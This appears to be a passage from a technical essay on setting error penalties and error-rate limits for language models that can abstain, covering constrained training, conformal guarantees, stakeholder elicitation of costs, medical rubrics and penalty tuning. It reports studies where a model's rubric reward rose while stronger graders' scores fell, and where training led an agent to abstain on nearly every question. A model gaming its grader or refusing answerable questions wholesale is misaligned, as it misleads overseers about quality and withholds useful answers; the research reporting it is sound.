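The multiplier also gives the number of correct answers gained or lost for each wrong answer added to or removed from the limit, when the change is small. In the first row of the table, allowing one more wrong answer per thousand questions would let the model give about 2.2 more correct ones, and allowing one fewer would reduce correct answers by about the same number.

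When the limit is on the answers given, the multiplier and the penalty are different numbers. Let r be the tolerated error rate among the answers, and μ the multiplier. The limit requires

(1 − r) × (share wrong) − r × (share correct) ≤ 0.

Each correct answer therefore creates a little room for errors, as well as being useful in itself. It earns 1 + μr, and a wrong answer loses μ(1 − r). Dividing both by the reward for a correct answer gives the penalty on the standard scale:

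λ = μ(1 − r)/(1 + μr).

In the example with r = 0.05, the multiplier μ is 18 and the penalty λ is 9. If a developer used 18 as the penalty, the confidence threshold would be about 0.95, and the model would answer only 53 questions per thousand instead of 100.

### Adjusting λ during training

In practice nobody knows beforehand how a model's confidence is distributed, and training changes it. The developer can find λ by trial and correction instead:

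1. Choose the limit and a starting penalty, such as λ = 1.
2. Train on a batch of questions with rewards of 1, 0 and −λ.
3. Measure the error rate in the batch, with the same denominator as the limit.
4. Raise λ if the error rate is above the limit and lower it if the rate is below, but never take it below zero.
5. Go back to step 2.

The usual rule for step 4 is

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (error rate − limit)),

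where η is a step size. With η = 10 and a limit of 5%, an error rate of 12% raises λ by 0.7, and a rate of 3% lowers it by 0.2. If the process settles, it settles where the error rate equals the limit, or at λ = 0 if the model would stay within the limit anyway.

Two recent papers use such a loop on language models, though to limit harmful content rather than wrong answers. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) trains a model to be helpful while keeping its score from a harm-rating model under a threshold. The multiplier rose while the harm score was too high and fell once the score was under the threshold, as intended. The starting model had already been trained with a fixed multiplier of 2, and the phase with an adjustable multiplier took only 20 training steps, less than an hour.

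Mohamadi and colleagues leave this adjustment to the developer. They recommend choosing λ based on the wrong-answer rate on a development set, together with the abstention rate, the accuracy of the answers and the reward in deployment.

*Safety as a Budget* (2026) reports two ways the loop can go wrong. The researchers put a limit on harmful responses from models that handle both images and text. In one failure, their automatic scorer misjudged the amount of harm, so its bias, rather than the limit, determined whether the multiplier went up or down. They corrected the scorer with a few hundred labeled responses. A loop on wrong answers could fail the same way if its grader is unreliable. Terven and colleagues point out that a grader that looks for exact matches can reject a valid answer that isn't on its list of accepted ones. If the true error rate is 5% but the grader reports 8%, the loop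 will keep raising λ on a model that already meets the limit.

The other failure came from group-relative reinforcement learning, which usually subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of the spread within the group. Suppose a model gives four wrong answers and four abstentions to the same question. The rewards are −λ and 0, the average is −λ/2, and the standard deviation is λ/2, so the wrong answers get −1 and the abstentions get +1, whatever λ is. If the loop raises the penalty from 2 to 20, the update from this group stays the same. He and colleagues found that most groups in their training contained only one or two distinct rewards, so this case is not rare. *Safety as a Budget* changed the calculation so that the multiplier kept its effect. With both corrections, harmful responses on held-out tests fell to 4.8%,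 from 8.9% under standard training.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) comes closer to addressing wrong answers, but its feedback loop controls abstentions. The researchers trained a search agent, a model that looks things up before it answers. They estimated its chance of success on each question and used these estimates to work out how often it should abstain. When it abstained more than that in a batch, they reduced the reward for abstaining. This should keep the agent from abstaining too often, but it sets no limit on errors.

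There is also an argument for keeping the error limit out of training. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) studied reasoning models with a hard cap on output length, which can avoid a wrong answer by reaching the cap before they submit one. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, a wrong-answer penalty makes the unfinished attempts score higher than the wrong ones. Training then favors not finishing, and there is no correct attempt to learn from. In the paper's experiments, models trained with a penalty reached the cap more often and submitted fewer correct answers. The paper's method keeps the binary reward for training and sets the threshold for answering separately.

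### Guarantees from held-out data

A filter that withholds low-confidence answers can enforce a limit on the error rate without any penalty in training. The developer runs the finished model on labeled questions not used in training and looks for a confidence threshold above which few enough answers are wrong. Because the threshold is based on measured errors, the confidence scores don't have to be calibrated. A model that reports 95% when it should report 80% can still have a suitable threshold, as long as its wrong answers tend to get lower scores than its right ones.

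A filter can look more accurate than it is by luck. One with a true error rate of 10% would still get 20 released answers in a row right about 12% of the time. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) dealt with this for image classifiers by putting an upper bound on selective risk that holds with a probability the developer chooses. Suppose at most 5% of released answers may be wrong, and the developer wants to be 95% sure of meeting that limit. A filter with a true error rate of 5% gets 59 answers in a row right with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%, so 59 released answers without an error are enough. With 300 released answers, the filter may make at most eight errors, a measured rate of 2.7%. A developer who tries many thresholds on the same data needs a stricter test, since one of them may pass by chance.

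These numbers refer to released answers. If the filter releases only one answer in ten, the developer needs about 590 labeled questions to get 59 released answers.

Conformal abstention, a method that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024, limits something else. As Terven and colleagues explain, it controls the probability that the system releases a wrong answer to a question, with abstentions counted as safe. This is the limit on all questions in the table above. In a simple version of the calculation, the developer takes n labeled questions and picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

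(wrong answers released + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ limit.

With 999 questions and a limit of 5%, the filter may release up to 49 wrong answers. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next question as if the system will get it wrong, which makes the guarantee hold for a finite set of questions. But the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still give a threshold that is too low. A system that gives wrong answers to at most 5% of all questions may also be wrong in 16% of the answers it gives, as in the table.

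Both methods assume that future questions resemble the labeled ones. Conformal methods require the labeled and future questions to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probabilities. A hospital that calibrates its filter on adult dosing questions has no guarantee that the error rate will hold once the children's ward starts using it. Even a filter calibrated on one set of trivia questions can do badly on a different set.

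### When the mix of questions changes

A change in the mix of questions changes the penalty that an error-rate limit implies, even if the model's confidence stays accurate on every question. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* argues more generally that the best threshold depends on both the target and the population of questions, even when the probability of being right on each question is the same.

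If a hospital limits errors to 5% of the answers given, and its dosing questions follow the even spread in the earlier example, the threshold is 0.90 and λ is 9. Suppose the hospital then lets the model answer an equal number of routine questions, such as visiting hours, and the model is 99% sure of each. These easy answers lower the average error rate, which allows more errors on doses. The threshold that gives the most correct answers within the limit falls to 0.66, and λ to 2.0. The overall error rate is still exactly 5%, but the model now answers about a third of the dosing questions instead of a tenth, and gets 17% of those answers wrong instead of 5%.

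The consequences of a dosing error have not changed, so a penalty computed from them would have kept λ at 9. The error rate on doses would then have stayed at 5%, and the overall rate would have dropped to about 1.4%. I think the most serious weakness of a single overall limit is that it allows the hospital to make its dosing answers worse by adding questions about visiting hours.

The hospital can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each kind of question, though each limit then needs its own labeled data. In trauma care, for example, error rates can differ by age group. Newgard and colleagues cite a review that found undertriage of 14% to 34% across all ages, but they also report rates of up to 51% among children and say that half of seriously injured older adults are treated outside trauma centers.

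### Limits that a model can't meet

In the same review, every undertriage rate was well above the published 5% target, while the overtriage rates, 12% to 31%, were all below 35%. *Undertriage of major trauma patients in the US emergency departments* (2014) found that more than a third of major trauma patients were undertriaged. To take them all, the country's level I and II trauma centers would have needed 51.5% more capacity, which the researchers judged not feasible.

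Trauma systems go on treating patients when they miss a target. A training loop that enforces a limit on the answers given would behave differently. Suppose a model is never more than 90% sure of anything, and its confidence is accurate. However it selects its answers, at least 10% of them will be wrong on average. With a limit of 5%, the loop keeps raising λ, and once λ passes 9 the best policy is to abstain on every question. The model then meets the limit only because it gives no answers that could be wrong. (Penalized training can also drift into constant abstention for other reasons, the subject of *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026).)

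A limit on wrong answers as a share of all questions doesn't have this problem, since a model can always meet it by answering fewer questions. If a model were 90% sure of its answer to every question, it could meet a 5% limit by answering only half of them. Its answers would be no more reliable than before.

A developer can keep the model from abstaining too often by setting a minimum coverage, much as trauma systems pair their limit on undertriage with one on overtriage. But the model may be unable to meet both the minimum coverage and the error limit. If λ keeps rising while coverage falls below the minimum, this suggests that it can't, and the developer then has to improve the model or relax one of the limits.

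### The cost judgment inside a limit

Deciding which limit to relax means deciding whether errors or abstentions matter more, which is the judgment the limit was supposed to avoid. The original choice of 5% involves the same judgment. With the even spread of confidence, a limit of 10% of the answers given implies λ = 4, a limit of 5% implies 9, and a limit of 1% implies 49. In the dosing example, the penalty was 10 when the hospital had good pharmacy review, which corresponds to a limit of about 4.5%, and 50 when the pharmacy was short of staff, which corresponds to about 1%. A hospital that kept a 5% limit during the shortage would give errors less than a fifth of their real weight.

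The College's limits also depend on how serious the outcome is. Its manual allows up to 5% undertriage when the count includes everyone with a high injury score, but 1% or less when it includes only patients who went to an ordinary hospital and died of potentially preventable causes. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* set its limit at 1.495 on the harm model's own scale because that value gave a good balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Choosing the limit this way meant weighing helpfulness against harmlessness, as choosing a multiplier would have.

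Supporters of limits can accept this and still argue that it is easier to start with a percentage. Once the developer has derived λ from the limit, the people who set the limit can check whether they agree with the result. If a limit of 5% of the answers given leads to λ = 9, the developer can ask the hospital's pharmacists whether they would give up nine correct answers to prevent one more wrong dose. If they would give up fifty, the limit is too loose.

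## The view that stakeholders should be asked

A hospital could also ask its pharmacists how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer before anyone sets an error limit or puts a dollar value on an injury. On this view, the comparison is a value judgment that belongs to the patients, clients, and professionals who live with the consequences. A developer may know better than they do how often a model is wrong, but that doesn't give the developer special insight into how much a delay matters to a nurse or a wrong dose matters to a patient.

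People can also agree on all the facts and still want different thresholds. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) describe patients with the same worrying blood test result for prostate cancer. One is fairly young, has children at school, and wants any lethal cancer found while it is still curable. Another dislikes invasive procedures and would rather avoid a biopsy.

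Researchers who don't ask stakeholders how much each kind of error matters still end up weighting the errors. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* points out that the area under the ROC curve, a common summary of diagnostic accuracy, fixes how much each kind of error counts. Measures that allow for unequal costs need someone to supply those costs. *UtilityBench* (2026) notes that AUGRC, one such measure for systems that can abstain, leaves open how to estimate them.

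### The threshold question

Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 to judge whether a diagnostic test or prediction model is worth using. The method depends on how many needless interventions a doctor would accept to catch one case. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, a doctor wouldn't do more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. Nine of the ten would be needless, so the doctor's threshold is a 10% risk of cancer, and the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as doing a needless biopsy. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* applies the same conversion to a man who would choose a biopsy at a risk of 20% or more, which means he considers missing a cancer four times as bad as having a needless biopsy.

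The ratio then serves as an exchange rate in a quantity called net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives)/n − (false positives)/n × t/(1 − t),

where n is the number of patients and t is the threshold. Since t/(1 − t) is λ, this is the ternary reward averaged over all patients, with a biopsy in place of an answer.

Stakeholders don't all have to give the same number. Researchers plot net benefit over the range of thresholds that reasonable people might hold, and compare it with the net benefit of intervening on everyone and on no one. If one model has the highest net benefit over the whole range, the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. On the SimpleQA results described earlier, GPT-5-mini beats o4-mini at every penalty λ above about 0.08, so almost anyone who minds errors would prefer it of the two. But above λ = 0.77, a model that never answers beats both.

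Someone still has to decide which thresholds are reasonable. Vickers and colleagues stop their curve for prostate biopsy at 20% because they think no patient or doctor should demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* tests a prostate model at 20%, 25% and 30%, and warns that none is a universal cutoff. At 30%, the model avoided 65 more biopsies than an existing rule but missed six more significant cancers.

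For dosing questions, it makes more sense to reverse the question and ask how many right answers a nurse would give up to avoid one wrong one, as in the earlier question to the pharmacists.

### Discrete choice experiments

Many people find it hard to come up with such a number, and a discrete choice experiment doesn't require them to. Participants choose repeatedly between hypothetical options described by the same set of features, as *Colorectal cancer screening preferences among physicians and individuals at average risk* explains. Researchers vary the values of these features and infer from the choices how much of one feature people will give up for another.

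Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, gave 75 patients and 50 healthcare professionals a choice between two scans for bowel cancer. The "enhanced" scan would find one more cancer in every 5,000 people screened, but it would also raise more false alarms. Each false alarm would lead to an unnecessary colonoscopy, which perforates the bowel in about 1 in 500 cases. They increased the number of false alarms step by step, up to 4,250, to see when participants would go back to the standard scan.

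The median professional accepted 1,250 extra false alarms for one extra cancer detected. The median patient accepted 4,250, the most the survey offered, so the true figure for patients could be higher. For polyps, which are growths that can turn into cancer, the medians were 6 for professionals and 22 for patients. These two ratios are calculated by applying the rise in the false-alarm rate to all 5,000 people, but only the 3,750 without polyps can have a false alarm. Counting only them gives about 4.5 and 16.5. With either calculation, patients accepted more than three times as many false alarms as professionals.

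If raising an alarm counts as giving an answer, the penalty λ is 1/1,250 for the median professional and at most 1/4,250 for the median patient. As with treatment thresholds, serious stakes make the penalty very low, because missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm.

Patients and doctors also differed in a study of anticoagulants, drugs that prevent strokes but can cause bleeding. *Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation* surveyed 152 patients and 164 physicians. The patients considered a disabling stroke 16 times as important as a less serious bleed, but only 2.6 times as important as a major bleed outside the skull. A survey about language models should therefore specify how severe the error is. If it mentions only "a wrong answer", nurses may picture errors of very different severity, and their numbers won't be comparable.

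### Metric elicitation

People can also compare whole systems. In *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018) proposed a method called metric elicitation. A doctor compares the confusion matrices of two classifiers, which show how often each is right and wrong on positive and negative cases, and says which classifier she prefers. If she trades off false positives against false negatives at a fixed rate, finding the threshold she likes best reveals that rate, because each rate has its own best threshold.

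The basic algorithm starts with the full range of thresholds, from 0 to 1. In each round, the doctor compares classifiers at five evenly spaced thresholds, in four pairs, and the doctor's choices rule out half the range. After five rounds, the remaining range is less than 0.05 wide.

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, were the first to try this with people. Their ten participants, aged 25 to 28, compared classifiers for diagnosing breast cancer. The inferred trade-offs varied widely. One participant valued detecting one more cancer as much as correctly clearing 1.8 more healthy patients, while two others valued it as much as clearing 31 more. All ten could say which error was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse, which is a good reason to infer the number from their choices.

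To check the results, Ali and colleagues had each participant make 15 more choices. The inferred exchange rate matched between 73% and 100% of them. This agreement is hard to judge because the researchers had no simpler method for comparison and many of the choices may have been easy. The highest ratios are also imprecise, because the search stopped before it could distinguish a threshold of 0.031, which corresponds to a ratio of 31, from one of 0.016, which corresponds to double that ratio.

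A similar method could work for language models that abstain. Suppose model A gets 60 questions out of 100 right and 2 wrong, model B gets 70 right and 4 wrong, and both abstain on the rest. A lawyer who prefers A gives up ten right answers to avoid two wrong ones, so her wrong-answer penalty λ is above 5. If she prefers B, it is below 5. Her choice between another pair of models can then test a higher or lower value.

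### Finding a threshold in seven questions

A developer can also search for the threshold directly. Would the user rather see an answer that is right 50% of the time, or no answer? If she prefers no answer, the next question offers one that is right 75% of the time. If she wants the 50% answer, the next one offers 25%. Each reply halves the remaining range, so after seven replies it is 1/128 wide, which is less than 0.01. A nurse whose threshold is really 0.90 would reply as follows:

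| Chance that the answer is right | Her choice | Remaining range for t | Remaining range for λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No answer | 0.500 to 1 | 1 or more |
| 75% | No answer | 0.750 to 1 | 3 or more |
| 87.5% | No answer | 0.875 to 1 | 7 or more |
| 93.8% | Answer | 0.875 to 0.938 | 7 to 15 |
| 90.6% | Answer | 0.875 to 0.906 | 7 to 9.7 |
| 89.1% | No answer | 0.891 to 0.906 | 8.1 to 9.7 |
| 89.8% | No answer | 0.898 to 0.906 | 8.8 to 9.7 |

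The developer can use the result in training without converting it to λ. Terven and colleagues give a correct answer 1 − t points, an error −t and an abstention 0. At t = 0.85, the scores are 0.15, −0.85 and 0.

When t is close to 1, even a narrow range for t leaves a wide range for λ. A threshold of 0.98 means λ = 49, and 0.99 means λ = 99. If the nurse turns down all seven answers, her threshold is above 127/128, so λ is at least 127. In the earlier dosing example without pharmacy review, λ was 500, which these seven questions couldn't distinguish from 127 or 10,000.

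For high stakes, it is better to search on a logarithmic scale. If λ could be anywhere from 1 to 10,000, the first question is about λ = 100, which corresponds to an answer that is wrong about one time in a hundred. The next question is about λ = 10 or λ = 1,000, depending on the reply. After seven replies, the top of the remaining range is about 7% above the bottom. But few people are likely to have a settled preference between one error in 500 answers and one in 535, so the last few replies may be guesses.

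One careless reply can also ruin the search. If the nurse accepts the 75% answer by mistake, all the later questions offer less than 75%, and λ can't exceed 3. Boone and colleagues repeated one scenario to check whether participants were consistent, and a developer could do the same.

### Rubrics written by experts

Experts have already put numbers on good and bad behavior by language models, though not as a single λ. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations published by OpenAI, has a rubric for each conversation that lists criteria and their points, which range from −10 to +10. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria in total and a median of 11 per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) reports that a response's score is the total points for the criteria that a grading model marks as met, divided by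 the total of the rubric's positive points.

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) did something similar for law and finance in *PRBench*. They recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. To weight a criterion, an expert picked one of six severity levels and then a number within it. A "critically detrimental" error, for instance, subtracts 8 to 10 points, and a "slightly detrimental" one subtracts 1 to 3. A second expert reviewed the criteria and agreed with 93.9% of them. This suggests that the criteria are valid, but a reviewer who agreed with a criterion might still have given it a different weight if choosing independently.

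HealthBench's weights are explained less fully. *GAPS* (2025) objects that people wrote and weighted the criteria "without a transparent rationale" for putting one ahead of another. So an outsider can see that an error loses 6 points but can't tell whether the physician was considering the likelihood of harm, its severity, or both.

The scale also limits the penalties experts can assign. Suppose a legal rubric has positive criteria worth 30 points in total and one criterion worth −10, for an error that makes the advice harmful. A response that meets all the positive criteria but makes the error scores 20/30, or 0.67. "I don't know" scores 0, unless the rubric gives credit for admitting uncertainty. The harmful response scores much higher, even though Akyürek and colleagues define errors at this level as ones that make a response fundamentally invalid, harmful or unethical. The two would score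 the same only if the rubric deducted 30 points for the error, but the scale allows at most 10. *PanCanBench* (2026), a set of rubrics for questions about pancreatic cancer, also limits each deduction to 10 points.

*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* raises each response's score to 0 if it is negative, so a dangerous response can score the same as an empty one. Akyürek and colleagues average the scores before limiting the result to between 0 and 1, so a very bad response lowers a model's overall score, as a penalty should.

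### Training on the experts' points

Several groups have used HealthBench's points as a training reward. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 4,500 of the conversations. They allowed negative rewards, so a response with serious faults could score worse than one that met no criteria. Their best 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.673 on conversations kept out of training, compared with 0.583 for a model trained by reinforcement learning alone. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model graded its own responses while training on the easier conversations, and it then outscored OpenAI's o3 on the hard ones.

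These scores show that models can learn to earn the points, but not that they avoid errors in the proportions the physicians intended. A model can raise its total by adding useful content while making just as many mistakes.

A model can also earn points it doesn't deserve. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench and found that its reward rose while its scores from three stronger graders fell. They then took 1,000 responses that had received credit for a criterion and deleted the content that the criterion required. The two graders used in training, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, still gave credit in 82.0% and 69.8%, respectively, of the cases where they had each credited the intact response. If the grader makes mistakes like these, the physicians' care in choosing weights makes little difference.

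As part of their remedy, Fan and Yoon increase the weights during training for groups of criteria that the model fails more often than average. They sort criteria into four levels of severity and don't let a less severe level outweigh a more severe one of the same type. This preserves the order of importance but not the exact ratios, which an elicited λ is supposed to supply.

Developers may not need experts to write every rubric. *ClinAlign* (2026) found that training on rubrics revised by doctors gave better results than training on the automatically drafted versions. But rubrics generated from general principles extracted from the doctors' work did about as well as the revised ones. This suggests that developers could set λ by asking clinicians to judge a few dozen representative errors and extending those judgments to the rest, though the study did not test penalties for abstaining models.

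### When stakeholders disagree

People often give very different answers to the same question. *Patient preferences for breast cancer screening* describes a US survey from 2000 of how many false alarms 479 people would accept for each life saved. One in five would not accept even 100, while 37% would accept 10,000 or more. Confusion may explain some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it.

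How to combine such answers depends on what they mean. Suppose one user of a model has a threshold of 0.5 (λ = 1) and another 0.99 (λ = 99).

| Method | Combined λ | Combined t |
|---|---|---|
| Average the thresholds | 2.9 | 0.745 |
| Take the geometric mean of the penalties | 9.9 | 0.91 |
| Average the penalties | 50 | 0.98 |

If each answer affects both users and a correct answer is worth the same to each, averaging their penalties gives the greatest total benefit, since the total loss from an error is the sum of their losses. If the two are estimating the same harm to a third person, there is less reason to let the higher number dominate. If they use the model separately, the developer may not need to combine their penalties, provided the model can work with a different λ for each user.

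One extreme answer can also distort an average. If nine pharmacists say 10 and a tenth says 10,000, the average is 1,009, but the median is still 10. Boone and colleagues had to use medians because 30 of their 122 participants preferred the extra cancer detection even at the highest number of false alarms offered. They gave patients and professionals equal weight and got a combined median of 2,250 false alarms per cancer. The data don't determine the weights, so someone who thinks the decision belongs to patients would use the patients' median of 4,250.

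Experts disagree about individual responses as well. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) covers 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians had judged whether a response met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgments, although OpenAI's researchers had attributed such disagreement partly to differences in risk tolerance and in how severe a problem seemed. The criterion explained another 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Replacing a few unusually strict or lenient physicians would therefore do little to reduce disagreement.

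Giving the physicians more information might help more. When a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of a split were about 2.5 times as high as when nothing was uncertain, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. The physicians were judging responses rather than choosing weights, so this evidence bears on λ only indirectly. Still, anyone surveying stakeholders about error costs should probably tell them who is asking the model, what that person will do with the answer and whether anyone will check it.

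### How the question is put, and to whom

Boone and colleagues' survey also shows how much answers can depend on presentation. When participants accepted the largest increases in false alarms, extra slides reminded them of the possible harms. About a third of those who had at first refused to trade then changed their minds (16 of 47 for cancer and 11 of 31 for polyps). This wasn't a clean test of framing, because the slides stressed the harms and some participants may have understood the question better the second time. But a developer who surveyed these people without the slides would have recorded different preferences. Recorded preferences could also differ if one survey describes an answer as "right 98% of the time" and another as "wrong once in fifty times".

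Surveys of stakeholders may also miss the people with the most relevant experience. Boone and colleagues excluded anyone who had had bowel cancer or was being investigated for it, to avoid bias. This makes sense for a study of ordinary people invited to screening, but it leaves out patients who know what a missed cancer is like. Three more patients dropped out because they didn't understand the task, and people who struggle with a survey about probabilities may also be less able to spot a model's mistakes.

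Participants may misjudge harms they haven't experienced. *Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* describes an online survey of 1,018 European women, of whom over 60% would accept a 20% rate of false alarms for a 3% chance of detecting cancer. The same review cites European studies in which women who had had a false alarm were still worse off psychologically three years later than women with normal results. An American study found that anxiety after a false alarm passed within a year. If the European results are right, some of the women surveyed may have underestimated the harm of a false alarm.

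Expert rubrics have a similar gap. Physicians chose HealthBench's points, and Boone and colleagues' results suggest that patients might have chosen quite different ones. A hospital that asks only nurses and pharmacists about λ could likewise get an answer that overweights the staff time a model saves. Asking patients as well can correct for this, but they may not know how often pharmacists catch errors. It may work better to ask patients how they weigh one outcome against another, and to ask staff how likely each outcome is.

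### What people say and what they do

Economists often prefer to infer preferences from behavior, because hypothetical choices have no consequences. In prostate screening, Vickers and colleagues write that urologists routinely biopsy every man whose blood test is above a certain level. Taken at face value, this implies a very low risk threshold for biopsy, since some of these men have little chance of a dangerous cancer. But the urologists may have had no better test, or feared being sued for a missed cancer.

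Developers have plenty of behavioral data from A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a system. Hiranandani and colleagues describe such a test as a comparison judged by the whole population of users. But users are unreliable judges of wrong answers, because someone who gets a false but confident answer and never finds out will behave just like a satisfied user, while someone who reads "I don't know" is disappointed immediately. A penalty inferred from ratings or return visits would therefore tend to be too low.

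Behavior is more informative when people can recognize a mistake and have to deal with its consequences. For example, when a nurse phones with a question about a dose, a hospital could ask its pharmacists to note how sure they are before they answer from memory or look it up. The confidence above which they answer from memory is an estimate of t, and the hospital can compare it with the number the same pharmacists give in a survey.

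## The view that the penalty is a training setting to be tuned

A penalty can produce a useless model even if every pharmacist in the hospital agrees on it. In one experiment in *To Answer or to Abstain*, a search agent earned 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. This makes λ about 0.05 on the standard scale, so the agent should have answered whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right. Training without the credit for abstaining produced an agent that got 49% of the questions right, but training with it produced one that abstained on 99.9% of them and got none right.

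The threshold formula gives the best policy for a given λ, but training may not find that policy. The researchers argue that models drift towards refusing because a search takes many steps and can fail at any of them, while a refusal takes only one.

Supporters of tuning conclude that λ is a setting to choose by experiment, like the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. The developer trains several models, each with a different penalty. The developer then counts each model's right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on questions kept out of training, and keeps the model with the best trade-off. Mohamadi and colleagues describe λ as the cost of errors in a domain, but they also write, in their paper's limitations, that "choosing λ is empirical".

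### One penalty, many outcomes

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried a range of rewards for abstaining on two small models, Granite (2 billion parameters) and Qwen (4 billion). They used MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. They trained on about 8,000 questions and tested on about 100.

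| Reward for abstaining | λ | t | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.6 | 0.38 | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.65 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

At λ = 1, Granite abstained on 78% of the questions and Qwen on 16%. Jha and colleagues recommend abstention rewards between about −0.25 and 0.3, but within that range Granite went from answering nearly every question to answering none.

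This contrast is weaker evidence for tuning than it looks. Granite got only 47% right when it had to answer every question, so abstaining on many of them was reasonable at a threshold of 50%. A weaker model should abstain more than a stronger one at the same λ, and someone who calculated λ from consequences would expect this.

Jha and colleagues' results in mathematics are harder to dismiss. On MATH, a set of difficult problems without answer options, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training. Reinforcement learning had hardly any abstentions to reinforce, so at λ = 0.6 the trained model never abstained, and it got 66% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues also trained a version of the same base model that first learned by imitation to say "I don't know" to the questions it had got wrong. After reinforcement learning with the same λ, this version abstained on 81% of the problems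 and got 9% right and 10% wrong. The two versions differed only in this extra step, but at λ = 0.6 the first scores about 46 per hundred questions and the second about 3.

On the medical questions, the same preparation had the opposite effect. Afterward, Granite abstained on 4% to 8% of the questions at every abstention reward (λ) from −0.5 to 0.1, so changing λ made almost no difference.

A developer can respond by setting the training penalty separately from the one that describes the deployment. Suppose errors in the deployment have λ = 1. Scored with that penalty, the Qwen model trained at λ = 1 gets 29 per hundred questions, while the one trained at 1.9 gets 38. Qwen with no reinforcement learning also gets 38 if the prompt offers "I don't know" as an option. With only 100 test questions, chance alone could move each score by eight or nine points, so the scores are not enough to tell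 which model is best. They are still a reason not to assume that training at the deployment's λ gives the best model for it.

### Why a neutral reward looked best

Wei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on CRAG, then tested them on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents. The contrast between λ = 0 and λ = 1 described earlier for a model without documents also appeared when the models could consult documents. Averaged over the four sets, the Llama model answered 52.2% of questions correctly and 47.7% incorrectly after training at λ = 0, and 44.4% correctly and 18.8% incorrectly after training at λ = 1.

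Wei and colleagues also tried R-Tuning, which needs no penalty. They sampled 256 responses to each training question, and if all of them were wrong, they made "I don't know" the answer for the model to imitate. The resulting Llama model got 40.1% right and 48.8% wrong, both worse than the model trained with λ = 1. They also tried changing the ternary reward to give a full point for abstaining on questions the model had always failed, but this didn't help either. They think this is because the list of failed questions was fixed in advance, while the model kept learning.

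They then varied the reward for abstaining and found that 0 gave "the best balance". The table below shows their results for the Llama model on CRAG, with retrieved documents. The last column adds a score at λ = 3, calculated from the same results.

| Reward for abstaining | λ in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
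| 0 | 1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues judged the three models by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the score at λ = 1. The model trained at λ = 1, with the neutral reward, scored highest. It is the best of the three for any λ between about 0.15 and 1.7, which covers a trivia game but not the dosing example, where λ was 10. At λ = 3, the model trained at λ = 3 scores highest, and it is the only one that does better than abstaining on every question.

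The paper allows for this. Its general formula includes a weight for abstentions that is "determined by deployment needs". Wei and colleagues try several values of that weight when they compare their method with others, but not when they choose among the three rewards.

### A penalty set by ability

*To Answer or to Abstain* moves further from the idea that the penalty represents the cost of an error. It uses an earlier version of the agent to estimate p, the agent's chance of success on each question. These estimates determine both the reward for abstaining and the expected number of abstentions. In the simplest version of the method, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns 1 − p.

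If the agent usually gets a question right (p = 0.8), abstaining earns 0.2 and λ is 0.25. If it usually gets the question wrong (p = 0.2), abstaining earns 0.8 and λ is 4. The penalty doesn't depend on the stakes, so a dosing question that the agent normally answers correctly would have a penalty of 0.25, and an obscure question about a football match could have a penalty of 4.

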